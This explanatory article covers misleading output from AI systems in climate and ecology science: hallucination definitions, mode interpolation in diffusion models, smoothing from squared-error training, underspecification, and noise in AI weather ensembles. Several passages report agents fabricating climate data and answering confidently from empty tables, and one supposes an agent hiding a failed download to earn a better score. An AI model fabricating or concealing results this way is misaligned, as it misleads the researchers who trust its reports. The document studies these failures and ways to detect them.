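# Misleading data from AI models in climate and biodiversity science, and how to detect it

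## What counts as misleading data from a trained model?

Climate science and ecology increasingly rely on data that nobody measured directly. Trained models forecast the weather, reconstruct rainfall where there were no instruments, identify animals in photographs and map where species live. Language models now also download the archives and write the analysis. Some of this output is false but looks right even to a specialist. *Misleading output* is data from an AI system that would lead a competent user to a false conclusion, whatever the cause. The error can come from the training data, the model, the analysis code or a person's decision to cheat, and a check that catches errors from one of these sources may miss errors from another.

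### Weather models, species models and agents

Forecasters traditionally use a physics-based model, a simulation that solves equations of motion, heat and moisture step by step. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state soon lead to different outcomes. Forecasters therefore run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts or simulations whose spread should express the uncertainty. Each extra run takes computer time, and rare events such as cyclones need large ensembles. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes SEEDS, a system that produces ensembles with less computation. It feeds a few forecasts from a physics-based model to a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps. Each sample is a complete map of the world's weather at a future date, and a typical SEEDS ensemble has 512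 of them. SEEDS is an *emulator*, a model trained to reproduce the output of a slower physics-based simulation. Other trained models do *downscaling*, which means producing a fine-resolution field from a coarse one, for example by turning a rainfall map with 100-kilometre cells into one with 5-kilometre cells.

Many of these models learn from a *reanalysis*, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physics-based model. The usual one, ERA5, has a value for every grid cell and hour, even where nobody measured anything, and is easy to mistake for a measurement. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, point out that a reanalysis is neither ground truth nor independent of models. In one of their own projects, a program subtracted a reanalysis of the past from a climate model's projection of the future and presented the difference as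 climate change. Part of that difference was the climate model's persistent bias, which produced spurious warming and most of an apparent regional drying. Both datasets were sound, but subtracting one from the other was a mistake, and it took an outside review to find it.

The basic unit in biodiversity work is the *occurrence record*, a report that someone saw a species at a given place and time. A *species distribution model* combines these records with environmental data. For example, it can use a few hundred sightings of a mountain frog, along with the temperature and rainfall at each site, to map where else the frog probably lives. The map is least trustworthy where conditions are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the data the model learned from, such as in a valley hotter than any site in the records.

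An *agent* is a language model that plans steps, calls tools, runs code and reports results. Kuznetsov's group built CMIP-Forge, an agent that searches an international archive of climate simulations, downloads what it needs, writes the analysis code and drafts the findings. Kuznetsov and colleagues have published a catalogue of 28 incidents from CMIP-Forge and three of the group's other systems. They warn against using the catalogue to estimate how often failures occur, because they collected the incidents to illustrate kinds of failure and did not sample them.

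### Definitions of hallucination

The popular word for all of this is "hallucination", which has had several meanings. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. Today it often means fluent text that is factually wrong.

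Rathkopf wants a definition that suits scientific data. In the August 2026 version of his paper, he calls an output of a generative model a hallucination if three things hold:

1. The output misrepresents the target system, on the standard reading of outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is not strategic. It is an unintended product of the generating process.
3. The model's own generating produced it. The model did not inherit it from the training data or from the inputs.

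Under the standard reading of an ensemble, a single SEEDS map shows weather that could happen. It is therefore a hallucination if that weather is impossible, but not merely because different weather occurs. Rathkopf's example is the relation between temperature and pressure. Warm air is lighter than cold air, so a warm column must be taller than a cold one to produce the same drop in pressure. A generated map can contain a temperature and a pressure height that are each believable but do not fit together. It then lacks *physical consistency*, the agreement of an output with conservation laws and with the known relations between its variables. The developers of SEEDS ran a few checks for physical consistency on individual maps, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out inconsistent ones.

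The second condition excludes idealisations. A climate modeller who treats the ocean as one well-mixed layer misrepresents it on purpose, and colleagues who use the results allow for that.

A model's output can meet the three conditions without misleading anyone. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, sometimes generates a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. It also gives each part of the structure a confidence score, and a low score for that stretch indicates that the shape is unreliable. The shape is still a hallucination, but it misleads only people who ignore the score. The scores are useful only if they have good *calibration*, meaning that the stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur.

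Machine-learning researchers often define hallucination by probability instead. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, write the set of hallucinations as

$$H_\epsilon(q) = \{x : q(x) < \epsilon\}$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability density of an output $x$ under the real data distribution and $\epsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. In one experiment they made images with three columns, the first for a triangle, the second for a square and the third for a pentagon, each present half the time. No training image could contain the same shape twice. A diffusion model trained on these images nevertheless produced a small fraction with two of the same shape. Aithal and colleagues also found that such samples fluctuate unusually strongly in the last steps of generation. A filter built on that fluctuation removed over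 95% of the hallucinations in their synthetic datasets and kept 96% of the legitimate samples.

Rathkopf accepts a density threshold as a filter for synthetic data but objects to using it in science, because scientists use generative models partly to find structure that the training data do not show. An output that falls between known clusters may be an error or a discovery, and the threshold discards it either way.

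I think the objection lands, though more on the filter than on the formula.

 

In the formula, $q$ is the true distribution, so a real but unrecorded kind of storm has a density above zero and does not count as a hallucination. Aithal and colleagues could apply the formula strictly because they had built the data themselves. Nobody knows the true distribution of rainfall, so a filter for real weather has to rely on the training record or some other substitute, and a downpour heavier than any in the record then looks like an error. It is at least as worrying that an ordinary rainfall figure can be false for the month in question, and no density threshold will flag it. Still, one practical advantage of the probabilistic approach is that software can apply it without knowing the right answer. Rathkopf's definition, by contrast, requires independent knowledge of the thing studied, and he concedes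 that without it, building a reliable workflow around a generative model may be impossible.

Liu and colleagues offer a third definition. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. Claims that nobody can evaluate count as unknown. People working with climate data often don't state which reference world they are using. A model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly makes no errors if ERA5 is the reference world, but it may make many if the reference world is actual rainfall.

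### One rainfall table, six histories

Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether a species of mountain frog could live in a remote river basin with no rain gauges. She gets a table of monthly rainfall from an AI system, which lists 210 millimetres for July. The true figure, which nobody measured, is 140. Given the 210 figure, her species distribution model marks the basin as good habitat. The wrong number could have arisen in six ways.

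In the first case, the reanalysis overestimates rainfall over mountains, and a downscaling model trained on it has learned to do the same. This is *inherited error*. The model has reproduced its source faithfully, so the figure does not meet Rathkopf's third condition and is not a hallucination. Faulty inputs have the same effect. Kuznetsov and colleagues found precipitation files whose declared unit did not match the values, and the only clue to the right conversion was a comment in someone's code.

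The error is a *hallucination* in Rathkopf's sense if the reanalysis is correct but the downscaling model, while filling in fine detail, adds a band of storms over the basin that neither the coarse input nor the training data support.

*Fabrication* means presenting values as measured, computed or retrieved when they were not, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. If the ecologist's agent fails to download the data and instead writes code that labels twelve random numbers as reanalysis data, those numbers are fabricated. Kuznetsov and colleagues caught agents fabricating climate-model output. In another of their sessions, the system received an empty data table and still gave a confident answer. A fabricated number can be correct, because it is the false account of its origin that makes it fabricated. One answer in the catalogue put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the coast,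 which was roughly right, but the data supplied included no such distance.

In the fourth history, the agent downloads the right data but analyses them incorrectly. Its script averages a rectangle around the basin instead of the basin itself, and the rectangle includes the wet slope beyond the ridge. This is a *silent error*, a wrong result that looks plausible and triggers no error message. A fabricated table can also be silent, but here the data are real and the analysis is faulty. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, found a similar error when they asked language models to compute the water balance of six river basins, including the Amazon and the Danube. A script written by OpenAI's GPT-5 ignored how much of each coastal grid cell is land, which pulled the averages towards zero. The finished figure looked professional, and its values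 were within 1–2% of the reference. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from an obvious failure, such as a run by a smaller model that gave five of the six basins identical rainfall.

Errors that trigger no warning can go unnoticed for years. In a climate-advice system from Kuznetsov's group, the code that looked up local wildlife had the two coordinates swapped, and for over two years it returned species lists for the wrong places. When a deep-sea fish appeared in the answer to a question about an inland garden, the language model's text described it as a sign that the sea was near.

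The fifth possibility is *deliberate deception by the model*. The download fails as before, but this time the agent produces the false table and hides the failure because a finished-looking table earns it a better score. The ecologist receives the same twelve numbers as in the case of plain fabrication, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of the agent's intent from outside the table.

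Finally, a person may cheat. A consultant asks a chatbot for a year of realistic rainfall data for a mountain basin, then sells the output to the ecologist as gauge readings. This is *human fraud with AI tools*. The chatbot's output matched the request and became false data when the consultant labeled it as measurements.

### Why the cause matters for detection

Suppose the ecologist distrusts the July figure and asks for the table again. If the agent drew random numbers, the July figure will probably change. The storm band may also move if the downscaling model starts from fresh noise. But a model with an inherited wet bias will return about 210 every time, and so will the script with the rectangle if the agent reruns it.

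A well-known test for language models has the same limit. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, covers only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. The paper distinguishes such answers from errors learned from bad data, lies in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning, and argues that grouping them together is unhelpful. Farquhar, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. He considers confident, systematic failures the most dangerous.

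The ecologist could instead recompute the July average from the original reanalysis files. That would expose the random numbers and the rectangle, whether or not the agent meant to deceive her. But it would reproduce the inherited error exactly, because her check uses the same source as the table.

The water balance provides a check that does not depend on the reanalysis. Over many years, the rain that falls on a basin must roughly equal evaporation plus river outflow. Given decent estimates of those two, a table that is far too wet will stand out, but one with the right yearly total and a rainy season that starts a month late will pass. *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, a study of language models that produce numerical solutions to differential equations, reports a similar gap. A test for violated conservation laws caught catastrophically wrong solutions but missed those that had drifted out of phase.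 Detecting those required a second test, which checked whether each small step obeyed the governing equation.

The best check on the consultant is probably to ask for the *provenance* of the numbers, the record of where the data came from and what was done to them. Real gauge readings come with station coordinates, instrument types and raw files. An agent's log would likewise show the failed download. But even a complete and accurate record is of limited use for detecting the inherited error. The ecologist could see exactly how 210 was derived from the reanalysis and still have no reason to suspect that the reanalysis was too wet.

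## Why do trained models produce values that look right and are wrong?

A trained model can produce false values even if its training data are correct, its code has no bugs and nobody is cheating. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it scores well on some measure, but a model of rainfall, for example, can score well and still get the rainfall wrong. The kind of false value depends on the measure and the type of model.

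### Averages that never occur

Many AI weather models train on squared error. The training software looks for the settings that minimize the average squared difference between predicted and true values.

Suppose that under a certain weather pattern a site gets either no rain or 40 mm in a day, with equal chance, and nothing in the model's input indicates which. A prediction of $p$ millimetres then has an expected squared error of

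$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-p)^2 = (p-20)^2 + 400$$

Suppose a site gets no rain half the time and 40 mm the other half, and a model is trained to minimize mean squared error. Predicting 20 mm every time gives the lowest error, 400, even though that amount never falls there. Predicting 0 or 40 mm every time gives 800, although either prediction would be exactly right half the time.

Over a month of such days, the model would predict 600 mm, about the right total. But an ecologist who needs to know how often her frogs' ponds dry out would see thirty moderately wet days, with no dry days or downpours. Checking the monthly total would not reveal the error. Downscaling is prone to the same averaging because many fine rainfall patterns fit a single coarse value.

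In general, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average of everything that could follow the present state. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation*, Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026) trace several known faults of AI weather models to this fact. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small network on squared error to predict the next state of a system that jumps at random between −1, 0 and 1 with fixed probabilities. From state 0 the network predicted about 0.75, and none of its three predictions matched a possible state of the system.

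If the model is trained on absolute error instead, the best prediction is the median. With a 40% chance of the 40 mm downpour, the median is 0 mm, so the model forecasts a dry day every time.

Averaging can also break physical laws that every possible outcome obeys. Suppose the wind at some point will blow at 10 metres per second, either from the west or from the east. Each kilogram of air carries 50 joules of kinetic energy in both cases, but the average of the two winds is zero, which has no kinetic energy. Ding and colleagues make the general point that if the governing equations are nonlinear and the future is uncertain, the conditional mean is generally not a solution of those equations. Averaging still preserves any total that is a plain sum of the predicted variables, so some conservation checks will pass.

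They tested the idea on a simulated fluid in which two layers slide past each other and roll up into vortices. They ran the simulation 200 times from the same start, adding tiny random disturbances along the way so that similar states could develop differently. They then trained two networks with the same basic design, one to minimise squared error and the other as a diffusion model, which draws one possible next state at a time. The first network had the lower error (0.090 against 0.109), but its forecasts lost the small vortices and sharp gradients as they went on. The total momentum along the flow in its forecasts also drifted upwards by 2–5%, while in the reference simulation it stayed within 0.05%.

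The most convincing evidence that averaging causes the smoothness came from averaging ten of the diffusion model's forecasts. The individual forecasts had kept their detail, but their average was smooth and looked much like the output of the squared-error network. The advantage of diffusion on physical measures is harder to judge. The range of improvements that Ding and colleagues report for momentum covers only the best diffusion samples, and the squared-error network did slightly better in one of the four runs for which they report errors in rotation.

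### Samples from the gaps between clusters

Diffusion models largely escape the averaging problem but have one of their own, which comes from the way they turn noise into data. During training, the software takes a real example and adds random noise to it over many steps, until only noise is left. The version after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

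where $x_0$ is the original, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$ and learns to estimate the noise in it. To generate something new, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step.

Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the *score function*, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which gives the direction in which the data become more probable at each point. If the real data form two tight clusters on a line, at 1 and at 2, the score points towards 1 just below 1.5 and towards 2 just above it. Near the end of generation, when little noise is left, the true score reverses over a very short distance around the midpoint. Neural networks have trouble fitting such jumps. The learned score changes more gradually, so a sample near the midpoint gets only a weak push towards either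 cluster and can end up stuck between them.

Aithal and colleagues call this *mode interpolation*, where a mode is a cluster of probable data. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three narrow clusters at 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million samples. Some fell between neighbouring clusters, where there was no training data. This happened less often with more training data, more denoising steps, or a wider gap between clusters. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the second. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, the stray samples lay only between nearest neighbours.

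Aithal and colleagues had built the data themselves, so they could also calculate the exact score function. When they used it in place of the learned one, the stray samples disappeared. This is good evidence that the network's smooth approximation caused the stray samples, rather than the denoising procedure.

The link is less direct for images. In the experiment with triangles, squares and pentagons, about 5% of the generated images repeated a shape, but the repeated shapes were crisp, not blurred averages of two pictures. Aithal and colleagues found the interpolation in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between images with a square near the top and images with a square near the bottom. They inferred this from a two-dimensional projection of a space with many more dimensions, which is weaker evidence than the test with the exact score.

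They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. They labelled roughly 130 generated hands by eye and found that 40 had missing or extra fingers. Nothing blocked the view of the hands in the training photographs, so these errors don't fit the common explanation that web photographs often show hands partly hidden, for example behind a cup. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied similar failures in images of animals, faces and hands in *RODS*, and likewise attribute them to poor score estimates where data are sparse.

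When a model generates an image of a six-fingered hand, every finger may look fine, and only the number is wrong. Models learn local patterns well because these recur constantly in training data, but relations between distant parts are subtler and harder to learn, according to *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf 2026), the latest version of the paper that proposed the three-part definition of hallucination.

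The same thing can happen between two weather variables. Training data might contain two kinds of saturated air, one at 0 °C with a water vapour pressure of about 6 hectopascals and one at 30 °C with about 42. A sample halfway between them has a temperature of 15 °C and a vapour pressure of 24. Both values are ordinary, but air at 15 °C is saturated at about 17 hectopascals, so the sample has a relative humidity above 140%. In real air, the excess vapour would have condensed into cloud droplets long before that point. A program that checks each variable against its usual range would accept the sample, because the error shows up only when the two are compared. A model trained to minimise squared error could produce the same sample if it could not tell which of the two air masses would arrive.

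The experiments with clusters, shapes and hands do not measure how often weather emulators make this error. Many weather variables change continuously, unlike the number of fingers on a hand, so there may be fewer gaps in which a model can generate false values. Adding generated data to a training archive could make such errors more common. When Aithal and colleagues trained each new model on the previous model's images, the share of images with repeated shapes grew exponentially.

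### Equal scores, different models

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. This helps them catch a model that has merely memorised its examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that a training procedure can still return many different models with equally good held-out scores, and calls such a procedure *underspecified*. The model developers get then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting values.

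D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so the early case counts determine that difference and little else. For example, $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the standard equations predict a peak of about 1.5% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 48% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found pairs of models that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The model's structure was correct, because they had generated the data from the same equations they were fitting. The predicted peak depended on the value of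 $D$ from which the fitting software happened to start.

Large networks behave in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also trained ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Two copies with almost the same calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one.

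The example closest to ecology comes from genetics, where many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of them as a stand-in for the others. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that used different stand-ins, based on data from mostly British participants in a large medical database. All performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance on non-British participants varied far more. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135, so the British scores were of little use for choosing a model for non-British people.

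A similar ambiguity arises in species distribution models. If all the wet sites in the frog records are also cool, one model may rely on rainfall and another on temperature, and both will fit the records but give different predictions for a basin that is wet and hot. The ecologist cannot choose between them from the score alone, and the map she gets may depend on which variable the software happened to use. Likewise, a rainfall model with an excellent average score over Europe, where gauges are dense, may be inaccurate for a mountain range in another climate.

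Underspecification differs from a misleading pattern in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink did help predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so retraining with a new seed would probably produce another model that relies on it. With underspecification, the predictions of retrained copies should differ. But matching predictions don't rule out underspecification, because a handful of random seeds produces only a small sample of the models the training procedure could return.

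### A hidden signal in a map

A model can also meet its training objective in a way nobody intended. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes an example involving CycleGAN, a method that trains two image networks together. Here, one network turned aerial photographs into street maps and the other turned maps into aerial photographs. Training used about 1,000 images of each kind. The generated images had to look like real maps and photographs, and a photograph converted to a map and back had to match the original.

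The second requirement was supposed to ensure that the map represented the content of the photograph. The reconstructed photographs matched the originals almost perfectly, even for photographs outside the training data. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as a plain grey area, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

The map contained the dots as a faint, fine-grained signal invisible to the eye. Chu and colleagues boosted the map's local contrast, which revealed structure in areas that had looked blank. When they added random noise to the map, about three brightness levels out of 256 were enough to do nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels, did little harm. So most of the information was in the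 fine signal, not in the visible roads and buildings.

The training process can explain this without any intention to deceive. One map fits a vast number of photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places, so a map without hidden data cannot contain enough information to recover the original photograph. But training rewarded exact recovery, and a faint code in the map's pixels allowed this without spoiling the map's appearance.

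The round trip tested whether the second network could recover the photograph, so someone who used it to judge the map would have wrongly concluded that the map preserved the scene faithfully. A similar test of environmental data may look like independent validation when it only repeats the training objective. Chu and colleagues' experiments with noise and compression are more informative because training had not prepared the networks for them.

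### Why language models guess

Language models produce false statements for partly similar reasons. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain such errors in two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid statements with the easier task of telling valid statements from false ones. They prove that

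$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the model's probabilities misclassify statements from an even mixture of valid and false ones. The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of false ones. For a birthday it is small, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration and is usually small after pretraining.

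The result is most troublesome for arbitrary facts, where no pattern separates the true from the false. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper in *Nature*, explains the classical estimate behind this prediction, which uses the share of items that occur once in a sample to gauge how likely the next item is to be completely new.

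A monthly total from a minor rain gauge is probably a fact of this kind, since it may appear on the web only once, in a scanned report. Unlike with a birthday, the season and region narrow the likely range. A language model can therefore produce a believable figure without having any basis for the exact value.

The second stage, post-training, is supposed to reduce such errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, it often fails to because most benchmarks developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks encourage guessing.

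Right-or-wrong marking has the opposite effect to squared error. In the rain example, an answer of 20 mm would never earn a point, while 40 mm would earn one half the time. So it makes sense that weather models tend to be too smooth and language models too specific.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 75%. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews several explanations, also mentions a pressure from post-training, where the people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

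### Is hallucination inevitable?

Rathkopf gives two reasons to think that models which generate large, complex outputs will always hallucinate. The first is that there are too many possible outputs for any training set to specify which ones could really occur. A protein chain of only 100 amino acids has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences, and a global weather map has a similarly unmanageable number of possible states. A model that is supposed to produce something new therefore has to generate outputs that the data barely constrain, and some of them will be false.

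His second argument is that real data occupy thin surfaces within a much larger space of possible outputs. A photograph, for instance, is a very unusual arrangement of pixels. If the data lie on several separate surfaces, a model that interpolates between them will sometimes produce outputs in the empty space between surfaces, as the diffusion models did with the clusters.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither establishes how often models will hallucinate. They apply equally to a model that hallucinates in one map out of a million and one that does so in every second map. Rathkopf adds that even massive increases in training data will not remove these errors. The experiments of Aithal and colleagues are only partly consistent with this, since more data made interpolation rarer and the exact score function eliminated it. Some approximation error seems unavoidable, but how much remains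 depends on the data and the method. Developers can also rule out particular errors by design. For example, a model that calculates the height of an air column from its temperature and pressure cannot generate a height that contradicts them.

*The System Hallucination Scale* cites a stronger result for language models, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of work by Kalai and colleagues, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions disagree less than they seem to. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false claims but is useless, and Rathkopf's arguments concern models that have to generate something new. The practical question is whether a model can detect when it should abstain.

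A language model can decline to answer, but a typical weather emulator has to put a number in every grid cell. The nearest equivalent to declining is a mask or a confidence score for each cell, which someone has to build and test separately.

Rathkopf's main point is that even if a model cannot avoid hallucinations, the people who use it may be able to catch them. His best example is AlphaFold 3. Its developers first reduced the problem by adding training examples from an earlier model, which draws shapeless stretches of protein as loose loops instead of compact folds. They then had the system generate many candidate structures and rank them, so that fewer of the remaining hallucinations reach biologists. The ranking uses a part of the network trained to predict errors, along with rules from chemistry, such as a penalty for overlapping atoms. The developers found that, on data kept out of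 training, the selected structure became more accurate as the number of candidates grew.

SEEDS, the weather system, instead relies on generating many maps. One impossible map among 512 changes the estimated chance of a storm by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Rathkopf acknowledges that this works only if impossible maps are fairly rare and do not share the same error. If 50 of the 512 maps contained the same false storm, they would add almost ten percentage points to its estimated probability. The developers also compared the forecast probabilities with held-out weather data, which can reveal such a bias, but only for conditions like those in the held-out data.

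Underspecification is a harder problem for this approach than the occasional impossible map. Adding maps to an ensemble from the same trained network adds different starting noise, but every map shares the arbitrary choices made in training. If those choices make the network too wet over one mountain basin, all 512 maps can be too wet there, and their close agreement will make the wrong values look certain.

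## Do weather and downscaling models invent fine detail?

Models trained on squared error blur the small features of a weather map. Diffusion models restore fine detail, but that detail can be wrong. A generated map may have as many showers as a real one but in the wrong places, or its fine texture may be leftover noise that resembles weather. Several groups have checked for these errors, mostly under conditions close to the training data, where the models should perform best.

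### Energy at each scale

A map of the wind can be broken down into waves of different lengths, and its *kinetic energy spectrum* shows how much energy of motion the waves of each length carry. Meteorologists label the waves by wavenumber $n$, roughly the number that fit around the globe, so the wavelength is about $40{,}000/n$ kilometres.

In the atmosphere, energy falls steeply towards short wavelengths. At wavelengths longer than about 400 kilometres, it is roughly proportional to $n^{-3}$, where $n$ is the wavenumber, so halving the wavelength leaves an eighth of the energy. At shorter wavelengths, it is roughly proportional to $n^{-5/3}$, so halving the wavelength leaves about a third. The energy of noise that is independent from one grid point to the next does not fall in this way. If such noise contaminates a forecast, the forecast's energy spectrum levels off at the shortest wavelengths.

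Meteorologists also split the wind into a rotating part and a diverging part. Air circling a low-pressure system is mostly rotating, while air that rises in a thunderstorm and flows out at the top in all directions is diverging. If $u$ is the eastward wind and $v$ the northward wind, the strength of each part at a point is

$$\zeta = \frac{\partial v}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial u}{\partial y} \quad\text{(rotation)}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial v}{\partial y} \quad\text{(divergence)}$$

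At the scale of high- and low-pressure systems, the rotating part of the wind has far more energy than the diverging part. Random noise has about as much energy in one as in the other, so equal amounts can be a sign of noise. They don't prove it, because storms also produce a lot of diverging wind at small scales.

Neither test accounts for position. If every storm on the map moved 300 kilometres east, the spectrum and the split would stay the same.

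### Noise in GenCast's forecasts

GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, produces ensembles of global forecasts for up to 15 days ahead. Nature Asia's summary of the original paper reports that GenCast outperformed the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 97.2% of 1,320 targets and better predicted extreme weather and the tracks of tropical cyclones. The paper, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, also reports that individual GenCast forecasts are sharp and that their spectra closely match those of ERA5 at both 1 and 15 days.

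A 2026 study in *npj Climate and Atmospheric Science*, led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, examined the short waves more closely. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* summarises it for a wider audience. The team compared winds at jet-stream height in GenCast's forecasts throughout 2021 with those from two physics-based ECMWF systems, a single high-resolution forecast and an ensemble.

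At the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, the spread of GenCast's ensemble grew much as it should, but the results were poor below about 400 kilometres. In the physics-based forecasts, the smallest scales lost energy as the forecast went on, because the simulated air dissipates it. In GenCast's forecasts, the energy at those scales slowly rose and the energy spectrum flattened. The rotating and diverging parts of the wind also became equally strong.

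Kim and Yoon's team mapped how sharply the wind's energy changes from place to place, which makes the noise visible. In ERA5 and both ECMWF forecasts, thin filaments mark the edges of the jet stream. In GenCast's forecast, a grainy texture covers the map and the filaments are hard to make out.

Kim suspects that the grain is a remnant of the random noise a diffusion model starts from. The evidence is circumstantial, but the team found the same plateau in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble. AIFS-ENS is not a diffusion model, but it also takes in random noise, which makes its forecasts differ. If the plateau has the same cause in both systems, that cause is more likely to be the noise than the denoising procedure.

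An independent test partly supports this. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran or downloaded 50-member ensembles from four AI models, all starting on 26 June 2021, and followed them for five days. Energy built up at small scales in the forecasts of GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which both use noise that is independent from point to point. FourCastNet 3, whose noise varies smoothly in space and time, showed no steady build-up but had an artificial peak near 400 kilometres. NeuralGCM-ENS is a hybrid that solves the equations of motion for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. It was the only one of the four to lose small-scale energy over time, as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did, but it had too little energy at wavelengths below about 570 kilometres. The four models differ in many other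 ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the noise.

Chen and colleagues found no plateau in the spectra of GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, which all followed the expected $n^{-3}$ slope. But they averaged every forecast onto a one-degree grid, which removes waves shorter than about 220 kilometres, and used winds from lower in the atmosphere, so they may have missed most of the plateau. Both studies found that GenCast's short waves gain energy when they should lose it.

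Even so, *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, found that GenCast's spectrum was the closest to ERA5's of all the models tested. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had too little energy, while Aurora and two versions of FourCastNet had spurious disturbances at wavelengths of 400 kilometres or less. A forecaster who needs realistic sharpness might reasonably choose GenCast and disregard its smallest features.

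### What becomes of a tiny disturbance

Small features also matter because they affect the rest of the forecast. Thunderstorms amplify a tiny disturbance within hours, and it then spreads until, after about two weeks, it has changed the weather everywhere. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it implies that better measurements cannot extend forecasts indefinitely.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models for it. They started five forecasts per model from almost identical states, on the same stormy day in June 2021 that Chen's group later used. ECMWF perturbs its starting states by amounts that reflect the uncertainty in its measurements, and Selz and Craig shrank those perturbations to a thousandth of their size. They then tracked how far the forecasts drifted apart, using the *difference kinetic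 energy*

$$\text{DKE} = \text{var}(u) + \text{var}(v)$$

which is the variance of the two wind components across the five forecasts.

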